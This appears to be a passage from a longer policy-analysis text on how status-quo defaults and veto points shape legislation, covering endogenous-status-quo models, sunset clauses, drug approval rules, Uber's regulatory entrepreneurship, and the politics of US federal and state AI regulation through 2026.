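The policy legislators choose today usually becomes tomorrow's default. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2010) studies how this affects their votes. As in the model of inefficient policies, which Dziuda and Loeper later helped develop, circumstances change and a new policy needs everyone's consent. In this model, however, two players choose between only two policies, so neither can propose a worse one that would be easier to repeal.

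An example with invented numbers shows how the default can stop a change that both players want. A saver and a spender must agree on whether public spending is high or low. In a recession, high spending is worth 2 more than low spending to the saver and 6 more to the spender. In a normal year, it is worth 5 less to the saver and 3 more to the spender. Each year is equally likely to be a recession or a normal year. Spending is low and a recession has begun, so both would gain from raising it.

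If this recession year is the last year, the saver and the spender agree to raise spending. If one more year will follow, the saver has to consider that high spending will become the default. In another recession that would not matter, because both would choose high spending anyway. But in a normal year the spender would refuse to return to low spending, and the saver would lose 5. The chance of a normal year is one half, so her expected loss is 2.5. She would gain only 2 from high spending this year, so she votes no.

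With two more years to come, she has even more reason to refuse. She knows she will vote no next year whatever happens, so spending will stay wherever it is. If it is high, she will either gain 2 or lose 5 next year, an average loss of 1.5, and she will also enter the final year with the default that leaves her 2.5 worse off.

| Years still to come | Gain the saver needs now before she will agree |
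|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 |
| 1 | More than 2.5 |
| 2 | More than 4 |
| 3 | More than 5.5 |

Dziuda and Loeper find the same feedback more generally. Each player votes for the default she prefers unless the other policy is much better today. This makes disagreement more common, so each default lasts longer and the players have more reason to fight over it. If they care enough about the future, policy can stop responding to circumstances altogether. A player's bias depends on what she wants in the periods when the two disagree, so two people who both usually want high spending can still behave like committed opponents.

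The bias grows with more veto players or larger required majorities. It disappears under simple majority rule, because the voter in the middle can always change the policy back and has no need to defend a default. In the revised version, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) add that a rule making it harder to raise spending than to cut it may lead to more spending. Supporters of the spending will refuse even a cut they would otherwise accept, because they know how hard it would be to get the money back.

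Fights over the minimum wage may follow the same logic. A senator who wants $17 could reasonably vote against $10, because $10 would become the new default and might last another seventeen years. The model can't show whether this has happened, since it allows for only two policies.

An expiry date solves the problem in the example. If spending returns to low every year unless both agree to raise it, the saver can accept high spending in each recession without being stuck with it. The 2010 version of the paper concludes that such an automatic sunset improves welfare under fairly mild conditions. The 2011 version more cautiously suggests that, where the same shocks keep recurring, the default may need to follow the economy, as it does when a law indexes benefits to prices. But once high spending is permanent, the spender would lose 3 in every normal year if it began to expire, and he can veto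 the reform that would make the two of them more flexible.

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (2014), by Renee Bowen, Ying Chen and Hülya Eraslan, gives a reason to prefer a lasting default. In its model, one of two parties is chosen at random each year to propose how to divide a fixed budget between a public good that both value and payments to each party's supporters, and the other party must consent. If spending on the public good falls to zero unless they agree on it each year, the party out of power has to accept almost anything, and the proposer can keep a large share for its supporters. If last year's spending continues by default, the party out of power can refuse a cut. The party in power may also raise the spending to protect itself in case it loses power.

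Bowen and her co-authors prove that lasting programmes lead to more of the public good. Both parties expect to do better under such programmes if they are patient, power changes hands often, and they value the public good to a similar degree. The two models differ on expiry dates because they describe different dangers. In the first, legislators refuse a useful policy because they can't get rid of it later. In Bowen's, whoever holds power neglects something useful because the default does not protect it.

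### Sunset clauses

Thomas Jefferson made an early case for sunset clauses in a 1789 letter to Madison. He thought every law should expire after nineteen years because the living should not be bound by the dead. He argued that the power to repeal laws was not enough, since "various checks are opposed to every legislative proposition", and a law that lasts only because nobody has managed to repeal it may not have the people's consent. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property insecure and cause bitter struggles each time.

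Jefferson was right about repeal, but the same checks also make renewal harder. Under a sunset clause, a law's defenders must rebuild their coalition by a set date, and every veto helps its opponents. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another bill, but that bill failed and the ban lapsed in September. A majority of 51 senators likewise voted in 2025 to keep the tax credits.

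An expiring law is easier to keep when the party that supports it can pass a renewal alone. Republicans used their July 2025 budget bill to make permanent most of the income tax cuts that were due to expire on the same day as the enlarged insurance credits. They could have renewed the credits in that bill too but did not want to. The outcome depended on which party controlled Congress when the deadline came.

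Sunsets work more smoothly where few people hold a veto. Britain's income tax formally expires every year and Parliament renews it, as it has since the nineteenth century. The government has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords cannot block a tax bill, so the tax is unlikely to lapse by accident. The yearly vote still gives Parliament a chance to examine the budget.

In the United States, a sunset clause is easiest to defend for emergency powers, because keeping an unnecessary power may do more harm than losing a useful one. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators a temporary power to demand business records. The government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. When it came up for renewal in 2015, critics in the Senate could let it lapse, so its supporters accepted an end to bulk collection to get most of it back.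 If the power had been permanent, the critics would have needed to pass a reform over the supporters' objections.

Expiry suits health insurance much less well, because insurers set their prices months in advance and a family can't easily put off treatment until Congress agrees. Legislators often choose an expiry date to make a measure look cheaper, since official estimates count only the years it is in force. If they want a regular review without a sudden loss, they can require a vote on a set date and keep the law in force if the vote fails, but this gives up most of the pressure that a sunset creates. A law could also revert to a middle option, such as half the credit, so that neither side gets everything it wants from a deadlock.

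## Companies that launch first and change the law afterwards

People may generally do whatever no law forbids, so a company can start selling a product that nobody has yet regulated without waiting for a vote, while anyone who wants to restrict it must get a new rule past every veto point. Most software, including AI systems, reaches American customers this way. The same principle applied when the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, and shops in most states could sell newly made ones again without a new law allowing it.

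### Allowed until forbidden, or forbidden until allowed

American drug law has used both defaults. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The manufacturer could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally sixty days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress reversed the default in 1962, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and its maker must also show that it works.

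Because a new drug needs approval before it can be sold, delay favours the treatments already on sale. If reviewers spend an extra year on a new heart drug, the makers of older drugs keep their customers for that year, and some patients die whom the new drug would have saved. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the flow of new drugs, although the flow had slowed in other countries too. The maker of a vitamin supplement, by contrast, can usually sell it without approval, and the FDA must show that it is unsafe before removing it from sale, so delay favours the seller.

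The example of nine legislators who need seven votes shows how much the default can matter. If a new product is legal without restrictions by default (1 on their scale), the strictest rule that can pass is just under 5, the same limit as when their safety rule expired. If the product is banned by default (9), legislator 7 holds the deciding vote, and the loosest rule that can pass is just over 5.

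The product may also win customers while the legislators argue. If its popularity lowers every legislator's ideal policy by one point, legislator 3 now wants a rule at 2 and prefers no rule to any rule above 3. So the strictest rule that can pass falls from just under 5 to just under 3.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Some companies build their plans around slow lawmaking. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title to mean starting a business whose plan relies to a large extent on getting the law changed. Ordinary corporate lobbying usually defends a business that is already legal. American car makers, for example, have long lobbied against fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on a plan to repeal a ban on cars. A 2016 draft of the article adds that such a company need not change the law's text, because an official promise never to enforce a rule is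 worth as much to it as repeal.

The company often begins in a legal grey area, or claims to. It can argue that whoever wrote the taxi rules cannot have had smartphone apps in mind. Uber, which connects passengers with drivers through an app, changed its view of the law when this suited it. According to Michael Kang's *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), Uber at first worked only with registered limousine drivers and urged cities to prosecute its rival Lyft for using unlicensed ones. Uber's chief executive called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor". Uber then launched a similar service and adopted Lyft's argument that the rules did not cover such services.

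The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Uber cut fares by 25% and paid its drivers the difference, which attracted riders who would object if a politician took the service away. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, hundreds of whom emailed him, and it also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

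Barry and Pollman expect these methods to work best for a business that can add customers cheaply, contacts them often and appeals to both rich and poor. Rich users have more political influence, while a driver who needs the money is more persuasive in advertisements. A company can treat fines as a cost, but in some states people can go to prison for running an unlicensed money-transfer business, and payment start-ups have been more cautious. State and city rules are easier targets than federal ones because they usually change faster.

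Much of this comes from studying companies that succeeded. The electric-scooter firms Bird and Lime left scooters on city pavements without permission, reached 125 cities within a year and asked their riders to lobby officials, as Uber had, but cities still restricted them. Kang points out that the scooters got in pedestrians' way, and that the firms had no large workforce of drivers to speak up for them and no unpopular taxi industry to replace.

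### Weak enforcement and vetoes

Taxi law resembles the law on medicines more than the law on vitamins. Most large cities require a licence to drive passengers for money, so Uber often broke an existing rule rather than entering an unregulated market. Miami-Dade County, for instance, required customers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead. Uber operated there anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers. Robert Hughes, in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, puts the fines that Uber and Lyft paid there at about $4 million, or less than $400 for each of Uber's drivers. The companies could start because officials enforced the law too weakly to stop them, not because of a veto, and the county legalised their services in 2016.

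A veto can help such a company later, if legislators try to pass a rule it dislikes. Because Uber had launched without waiting for permission, it already had riders in Illinois when the legislature passed a restrictive bill in 2014. It asked them to petition the governor, and 25,000 signed within an hour. He vetoed the bill.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier et al., 2018) finds a similar sequence across the United States. Uber "successfully disregarded" the taxi rules without getting them repealed. Cities and states then created separate rules for it, largely on terms it accepted.

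### Austin, Philadelphia and California

In Austin, Uber lost a public vote but got the rules it wanted from the state legislature. Uber started operating there without permission in 2014, and the city legalised it a few months later. In December 2015 the city council decided to require fingerprint checks for drivers, as it did for taxis. Uber and Lyft backed a petition for looser rules and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. Voters rejected the proposal by 56% to 44% on 7 May 2016. Both companies left the city, and smaller firms that accepted the checks replaced them. According to Kang, surveys found that most residents managed without Uber and Lyft.

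A year later Texas passed a statute that replaced city rules for these services with statewide ones and did not require fingerprints. The House approved it 110 to 37 and the Senate 21 to 9, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin as soon as the governor signed it. Supporters could fairly say that drivers cross city boundaries and that the state legislature is elected too. But Austin's voters now can't restore fingerprint checks unless both chambers and the governor agree, or the chambers have enough votes to override a veto.

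Uber launched in Philadelphia in 2014, although city rules required medallions (a limited number of taxi licences), inspected cars and fixed fares. A court ruled in 2015 that the taxi rules applied, but the service continued. In 2016 the state legislature allowed it temporarily, until 30 September. A judge then ordered Uber and Lyft to stop, but they kept operating, and an appeal court lifted the order in October. The state legalised them permanently that autumn. Legislative delay did little to protect taxi owners, even though the service was prohibited by default for most of the two years, because Uber was already carrying passengers.

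California's dispute was about drivers' rights at work. Collier and colleagues note that drivers gained less than customers from supporting Uber, and that others took up their complaints in court, at first without success. In 2018 the state's supreme court made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who do not get the minimum wage or paid sick leave. A statute extending the ruling took effect in January 2020, but Uber and Lyft still treated their drivers as contractors. That August a judge ordered them to stop. The companies threatened to suspend their services, but an appeal court put the order on hold.

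Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies asked California voters to exempt them from a 2019 state law that classified many contractors as employees. Their measure, Proposition 22, kept drivers as contractors but promised them some benefits, including at least 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on a trip, but not waiting for one. The companies spent about $200 million and their opponents about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024.

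Here the companies did gain a lasting advantage from a veto. When California's voters pass a law by initiative, the legislature cannot change it without another public vote unless the initiative allows it. Proposition 22 allows changes only if seven-eighths of each chamber agree, so six of the 40 senators can block an amendment. Its opponents could ask voters to change it by a simple majority, but they would need to pay for another campaign against the same companies. However, an appeal court struck out a part that restricted laws on collective bargaining, and in 2025 the legislature gave drivers the right to unionise.

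### Whom the taxi rules protected

Defenders of Uber argue that the rules it broke mainly protected taxi owners, and the price of medallions supports them. A New York medallion sold for more than $1 million in 2013, and a licence can be worth that much only if it keeps competitors out. By 2016, after Uber and Lyft had arrived, the price was below $200,000. In Chicago it fell from $350,000 to less than $100,000. Anyone who tried to abolish the limit on medallions by ordinary legislation would have faced owners with a fortune to lose, while each passenger had only a few dollars a trip to gain.

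The limit on taxi medallions was easier to justify when cities introduced it during the Great Depression, because desperate drivers had pushed fares so low that they could not afford to maintain their cars. Hughes notes that investors now typically own the medallions and lease them to drivers, so the limit no longer protects drivers' incomes as intended. This is an example of policy drift, and the limit now benefits medallion owners.

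Other reasons for regulating taxis remain. Passengers cannot easily check a stranger's driving record or brakes, and limiting the number of cars also limits traffic. A study that Hughes cites found that Uber, Lyft and similar services were the largest contributor to the growth of congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. Hughes sees no such justification for a 2014 French law that barred app-based services from showing customers where the nearest car was before they booked.

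### Hughes's case against launching illegally

Hughes argues that in a democracy this strategy is presumptively wrong. A company expects everyone to respect its property, much of which, such as money and shares, exists only because of the law. Hughes uses this fact, which Robert Hale used to question the incomes of property owners, to explain what owners owe each other. The law that makes a taxi firm the owner of its cars also determines whom it must compete with. A rival that ignores those rules is taking something that belongs to the firm, and cannot fairly insist on its own legal rights while doing so.

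Hughes accepts that a business may break a segregation law, because nobody could reasonably defend such a law. But he thinks a business must obey a regulation it dislikes if the business depends on large or complex property rights, well-informed people reasonably consider the regulation just, and the business could seek a change through politics. The political process can be flawed, as long as the business can get a hearing.

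He is especially concerned about rules that officials cannot easily enforce. Suppose a city bans letting whole flats to tourists, to keep rents down. If a tenth of the residents ignore the ban, it may fail even if everyone else supports it. The minority then has something like a veto over the city's housing policy, without any constitutional right to one.

Hughes concedes that Philadelphia is a hard case. The agency that regulated its taxis had a reputation for patronage, and a Republican governor had appointed most of the agency's board, although the city was heavily Democratic. He thinks Uber may have been justified in starting while the law was unclear, but not in continuing after the 2015 ruling. By 2014 Uber had hired David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, so it could get politicians' attention. Hughes also takes the legislature's 2016 decision as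 evidence that it would have listened earlier. This evidence is weak, because by then Uber had spent two years winning over customers illegally.

### Kang's case for democratic feedback

Kang thinks this kind of lawbreaking can improve democracy because it shows the public what a company offers and forces officials to decide whether an old rule still makes sense. Few people had an opinion about taxi licensing until they had tried an alternative. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, regulators would have settled the question before most residents knew it existed. Kang doesn't claim that the company should always win. As New Yorkers got to know Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, many blamed it for higher rents and noisy visitors, and the city tightened enforcement.

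Kang is right that voters can learn things from experience that they can't learn from a regulator's hearing. But by the time they judge a service, it is already part of the status quo. A limit on Uber feels like a loss to people who use it every week, and the company has their contact details. In 2015, Uber added a feature to its New York app that purported to show the effect of the mayor's proposed limits, and it consistently showed a 25-minute wait.

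Money also affects how much voters hear from each side. Barry and Pollman report that when San Francisco voted on tighter limits for short-term lets in 2015, television carried more than 120 minutes of advertising against the limits for every minute in favour. Airbnb won by ten points. Austin's voters did reject Uber's terms after trying the service, which is the kind of feedback Kang values, but the state overrode their decision about a year later.

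### Neutrality between old and new firms

*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) focuses more on what a regulator should do once a new kind of business has appeared than on whether Uber behaved well. It describes four possible responses.

| Response | What it would mean for Uber |
|---|---|
| Block | Only licensed taxis may carry paying passengers |
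| Free pass | Taxi rules apply only to taxis, which Uber can then undercut |
| Apply the old rules | Uber may operate but must meet existing taxi safety rules |
| Write new rules | The city scraps medallions and regulates safety, privacy and pollution directly |

Biber and colleagues recommend that regulators stay neutral between incumbents and newcomers unless there is a strong reason not to, such as a danger to the public. Neutrality usually means one of the last two responses. It would also make laws last longer. Many American states, for example, banned car manufacturers from selling directly to customers in order to protect independent dealers from the manufacturers they depended on. Those laws later obstructed Tesla, even though it had no independent dealers to protect.

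Whether a rule is neutral still depends on the baseline. If a fingerprint check costs $40, a full-time taxi driver who makes 2,000 trips a year pays 2 cents a trip, while someone who makes 100 trips for Uber pays 40 cents. The taxi firm can call the check neutral because it is the same for everyone, and Uber can say that it penalises part-time work. Biber and colleagues admit that perfect neutrality is hard to achieve, and that a firm which loses a legal advantage will see the loss as a penalty.

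They also ask whether the city should compensate people who relied on the old rules, and think taxi owners have the strongest claim when newcomers don't have to follow those rules. If the city pays the owners, it can change its rules without having to protect them by keeping competitors out. New York did something like this in 2021, when it agreed to pay part of many medallion owners' debts and guarantee the rest. Some of these owners were drivers who had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy a medallion. Drivers who leased their medallions got nothing, although Uber had taken their passengers too.

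## AI law in the United States while Congress is deadlocked

Unlike Uber, AI developers in the United States seldom have to break a rule, because no general federal law requires a licence to build or release a model. Other laws, such as those on fraud and copyright, still apply. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies around the start of June 2026 to review the most advanced new models, but the reviews are voluntary.

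States may write their own AI laws unless Congress overrides them, which is called *preemption*. Deadlock in Congress therefore blocks both new federal rules for developers and preemption of state laws. This suits a developer who fears a federal licence, but one who wants to be rid of California's AI laws needs Congress to act, and has to get past the same vetoes as anyone else.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

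In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that Democrats could not filibuster. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Still, the moratorium failed because it lacked a majority, not because a minority blocked it.

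That autumn, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which few members of Congress like to vote against. Party leaders had used a similar method to pass the Medicaid cuts. But a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to agree. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking for another bill to attach it to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

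### Pressure on Colorado and Utah

Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also denied part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI laws were "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responds that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order did not itself repeal any state law, but a state may back down to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

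In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that existing federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center disputes the commission's authority to do this, and a court would have to accept the commission's theory before a state law could be overridden.

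By then, Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law. The original act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on 14 May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuits mattered, because Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed its start. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, so a change of mind within one party was enough to undo the reform.

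In Utah, opponents only had to stop a bill, HB 286, written by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. It covered developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days, and have a child-protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader, calling the bill "unfixable". A Utah House committee had backed it unanimously, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

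The White House has no vote in Utah, but it only needed to persuade enough state senators to leave the law unchanged. That victory may not last, because in June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he plans to bring the bill back next session. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law even though a tech trade group had asked him to veto it.

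### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Neither side can easily pass what it wants alone, but each can offer the other its support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that federal safety duties would leave safety advocates 4 units better off and developers 3 worse off, while preemption would leave developers 5 better off and advocates 3 worse off. If each side can block a bill, neither measure can pass by itself. Passing both would leave advocates 1 better off and developers 2 better off, so both sides would accept the package.

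Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a trade of this kind on 4 June 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that AI policy could last only if both parties wrote it. Their draft would have overridden state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors. The preemption would have expired after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers would then have needed another law to keep it, much as supporters of the larger health-insurance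 credits did in 2025.

The expiry date did not satisfy the draft's critics. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators signed a letter against the draft, warning that tech companies would use its preemption clause to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months and come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The reporting deadlines come from the bill's text.

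| Developer | Whom the tier covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Pay a licensed outside body to assess whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

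The bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would keep the default that developers may release a model unless somebody stops them. A large developer could not build or run a frontier model without a current registration, but registering takes only a disclosure statement and a fee, and officials do not have to approve the model first. A developer could publish its safety report on the day of release, whereas the 1938 drug law made manufacturers wait up to sixty days before selling a new drug.

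The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk partly by a threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. These limits protect developers from an official who keeps a model off the market on old evidence, but they also mean that a developer could switch the model back on if the department was slow to act.

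In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The House has not passed it.

In September John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft Senate bill that went further towards requiring permission. It would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government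 should have.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Preemption can set a federal *ceiling*, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or a federal *floor*, which overrides only weaker state laws. Suppose one state regulates AI developers at a strictness of 7 on the scale from 1 to 9, another has no rule (1), and Congress passes a rule at 4. The last column shows what a developer would do if it sold the same model everywhere and followed the strictest rule it faced.

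| Federal law | Strict state | State without a rule | Developer selling in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Ceiling at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Floor at 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

For this developer, a new federal safety law with a ceiling would loosen the rules, and one with a floor would change nothing. Developers like this therefore have little reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a floor. If a floor were worth only 1 to developers in the earlier example, a package combining it with federal duties would leave them 2 worse off, and they would block it.

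On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor, meaning that states could have stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would probably also need judges to decide which laws are stricter. For example, if a state requires faster incident reports than Congress does but for fewer kinds of incident, it is not obvious which law is stricter.

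Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national approach. He complains that some rules make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He thinks small firms suffer most and may withdraw from some states. His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That total includes $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions.

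Schruers's examples support a broader law than the FRONTIER Act. That bill would preserve state laws that protect minors, so companies could still face conflicting age checks. Small firms also have little to fear from state laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, since few of them could afford to train one.

Uniform national rules are easier to defend for catastrophic risks, because an accident with a frontier model might harm people in other states. And if developers follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, California's legislature in effect makes policy for Texans, who cannot vote in its elections. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, although this would leave much of what his own bill covered to Washington.

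Butler replies that Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of removing them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. Both arguments are stronger because a federal ceiling on state rules would be hard to update. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to Trahan's office, an official could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation. The official could use that power to exempt more developers but not to cover more of them. If better methods made it possible to train dangerous models with less computing power, the federal duties would not apply to those models, and extending the duties would take a new federal law that got past every veto. States would have more trouble filling the gap if courts read the ban on state frontier-safety rules broadly.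 They could fill it if Congress set a floor instead of a ceiling, or if the ceiling expired.

### Congress after the midterms

From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A bill that Trump is willing to sign will need four Republican votes in the Senate, unless Democrats end the 60-vote rule. Overriding a veto will take 67 senators and up to 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat votes to override, eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives would have to join them. Preemption will also be harder for its Republican supporters to pass, because they will need Democratic votes in both chambers.

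Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would require an off switch, make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, or pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep any law light, and welcomes this. On 1 December, Fiefia and Butler both said they did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how much a bill would cover.

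Congress can still pass bills on some issues. The Senate voted 62 to 33 on 19 November for a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, and the House approved it 249 to 176 on 1 December (HPPR, *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews*, 2026). Trump has said he will sign it. The bill faced the same veto points as an AI bill would, but enough members of both parties preferred it to existing law.

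Meanwhile the Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. If these states pass strict AI laws, developers will have more to gain from federal preemption and may offer more in return, but safety advocates will have more to lose from a federal ceiling on state rules and may refuse terms they would have accepted in June.

### Callander's race between regulators and industry

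Time may also change who can block a law. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Many harms appear only once people use the technology widely, so regulators can't discover them all in a laboratory before letting companies sell it. By the time these harms appear, the industry has grown and can turn some of its market power into political power. Regulators may then know which rule they want but be too weak to impose it.

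Steven Callander, an economist at Stanford, gives four sources of this political power: how many votes depend on the industry, where those votes are, how much money the industry has, and how sympathetic the public is to it. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 elections.

Vetoes give regulators less time to pass a rule before an industry can block it. If changing a law takes seven votes out of nine, the industry can stop a new rule with three legislators. Suppose it wins over one legislator a year, and regulators need four years to find the right rule. The industry will be able to block the rule a year before they find it. Under simple majority, the industry would need five legislators, which would take five years, so regulators would still have time.

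The 2026 elections give some support to Callander's account of how industries use money. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned for light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Of its 48 candidates for Congress, 41 won. But many were in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

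Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Even this is weak evidence that industry money decides elections, because Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores while Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him. The race also hurt the winning side, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

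The industry had plenty of money but little public sympathy. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Callander argues that politicians ignore opinions only when these don't affect votes, so he would expect them to respond. But the second question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre in her town may have no opinion on audits of frontier models. The war with Iran and fuel prices also hurt Republicans, so AI alone doesn't explain the Democrats' victory.

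The results also do not show that the industry has lost the power to block laws, even if it is too unpopular to win new ones. To block a law, it may need only 41 senators, or a president who agrees with it, and Trump's term has two years left. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the elections that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### Callander's remedies

Callander suggests that Congress give an independent agency authority over AI early, before the industry can block it. The filibuster would then protect the agency, because the industry would need 60 senators to abolish it by ordinary legislation. Callander would prefer a new agency for AI, since companies might capture an existing one. At the least, Congress should decide in advance which existing agency is responsible, so that companies cannot seek out the friendliest one.

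His own example shows how limited this protection can be. He thinks finance would look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s rather than after. But in 2025, although the law that created the bureau stayed in force, the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work and tried to dismiss most of them. Congress also roughly halved the bureau's funding limit in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. The FRONTIER Act would offer even less protection, because it would give authority to an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce.

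Callander's other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has everything it needs for political power. For example, the government might keep the firms with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message. Competing firms would also lobby against each other, which might reveal what they know about the technology's risks.

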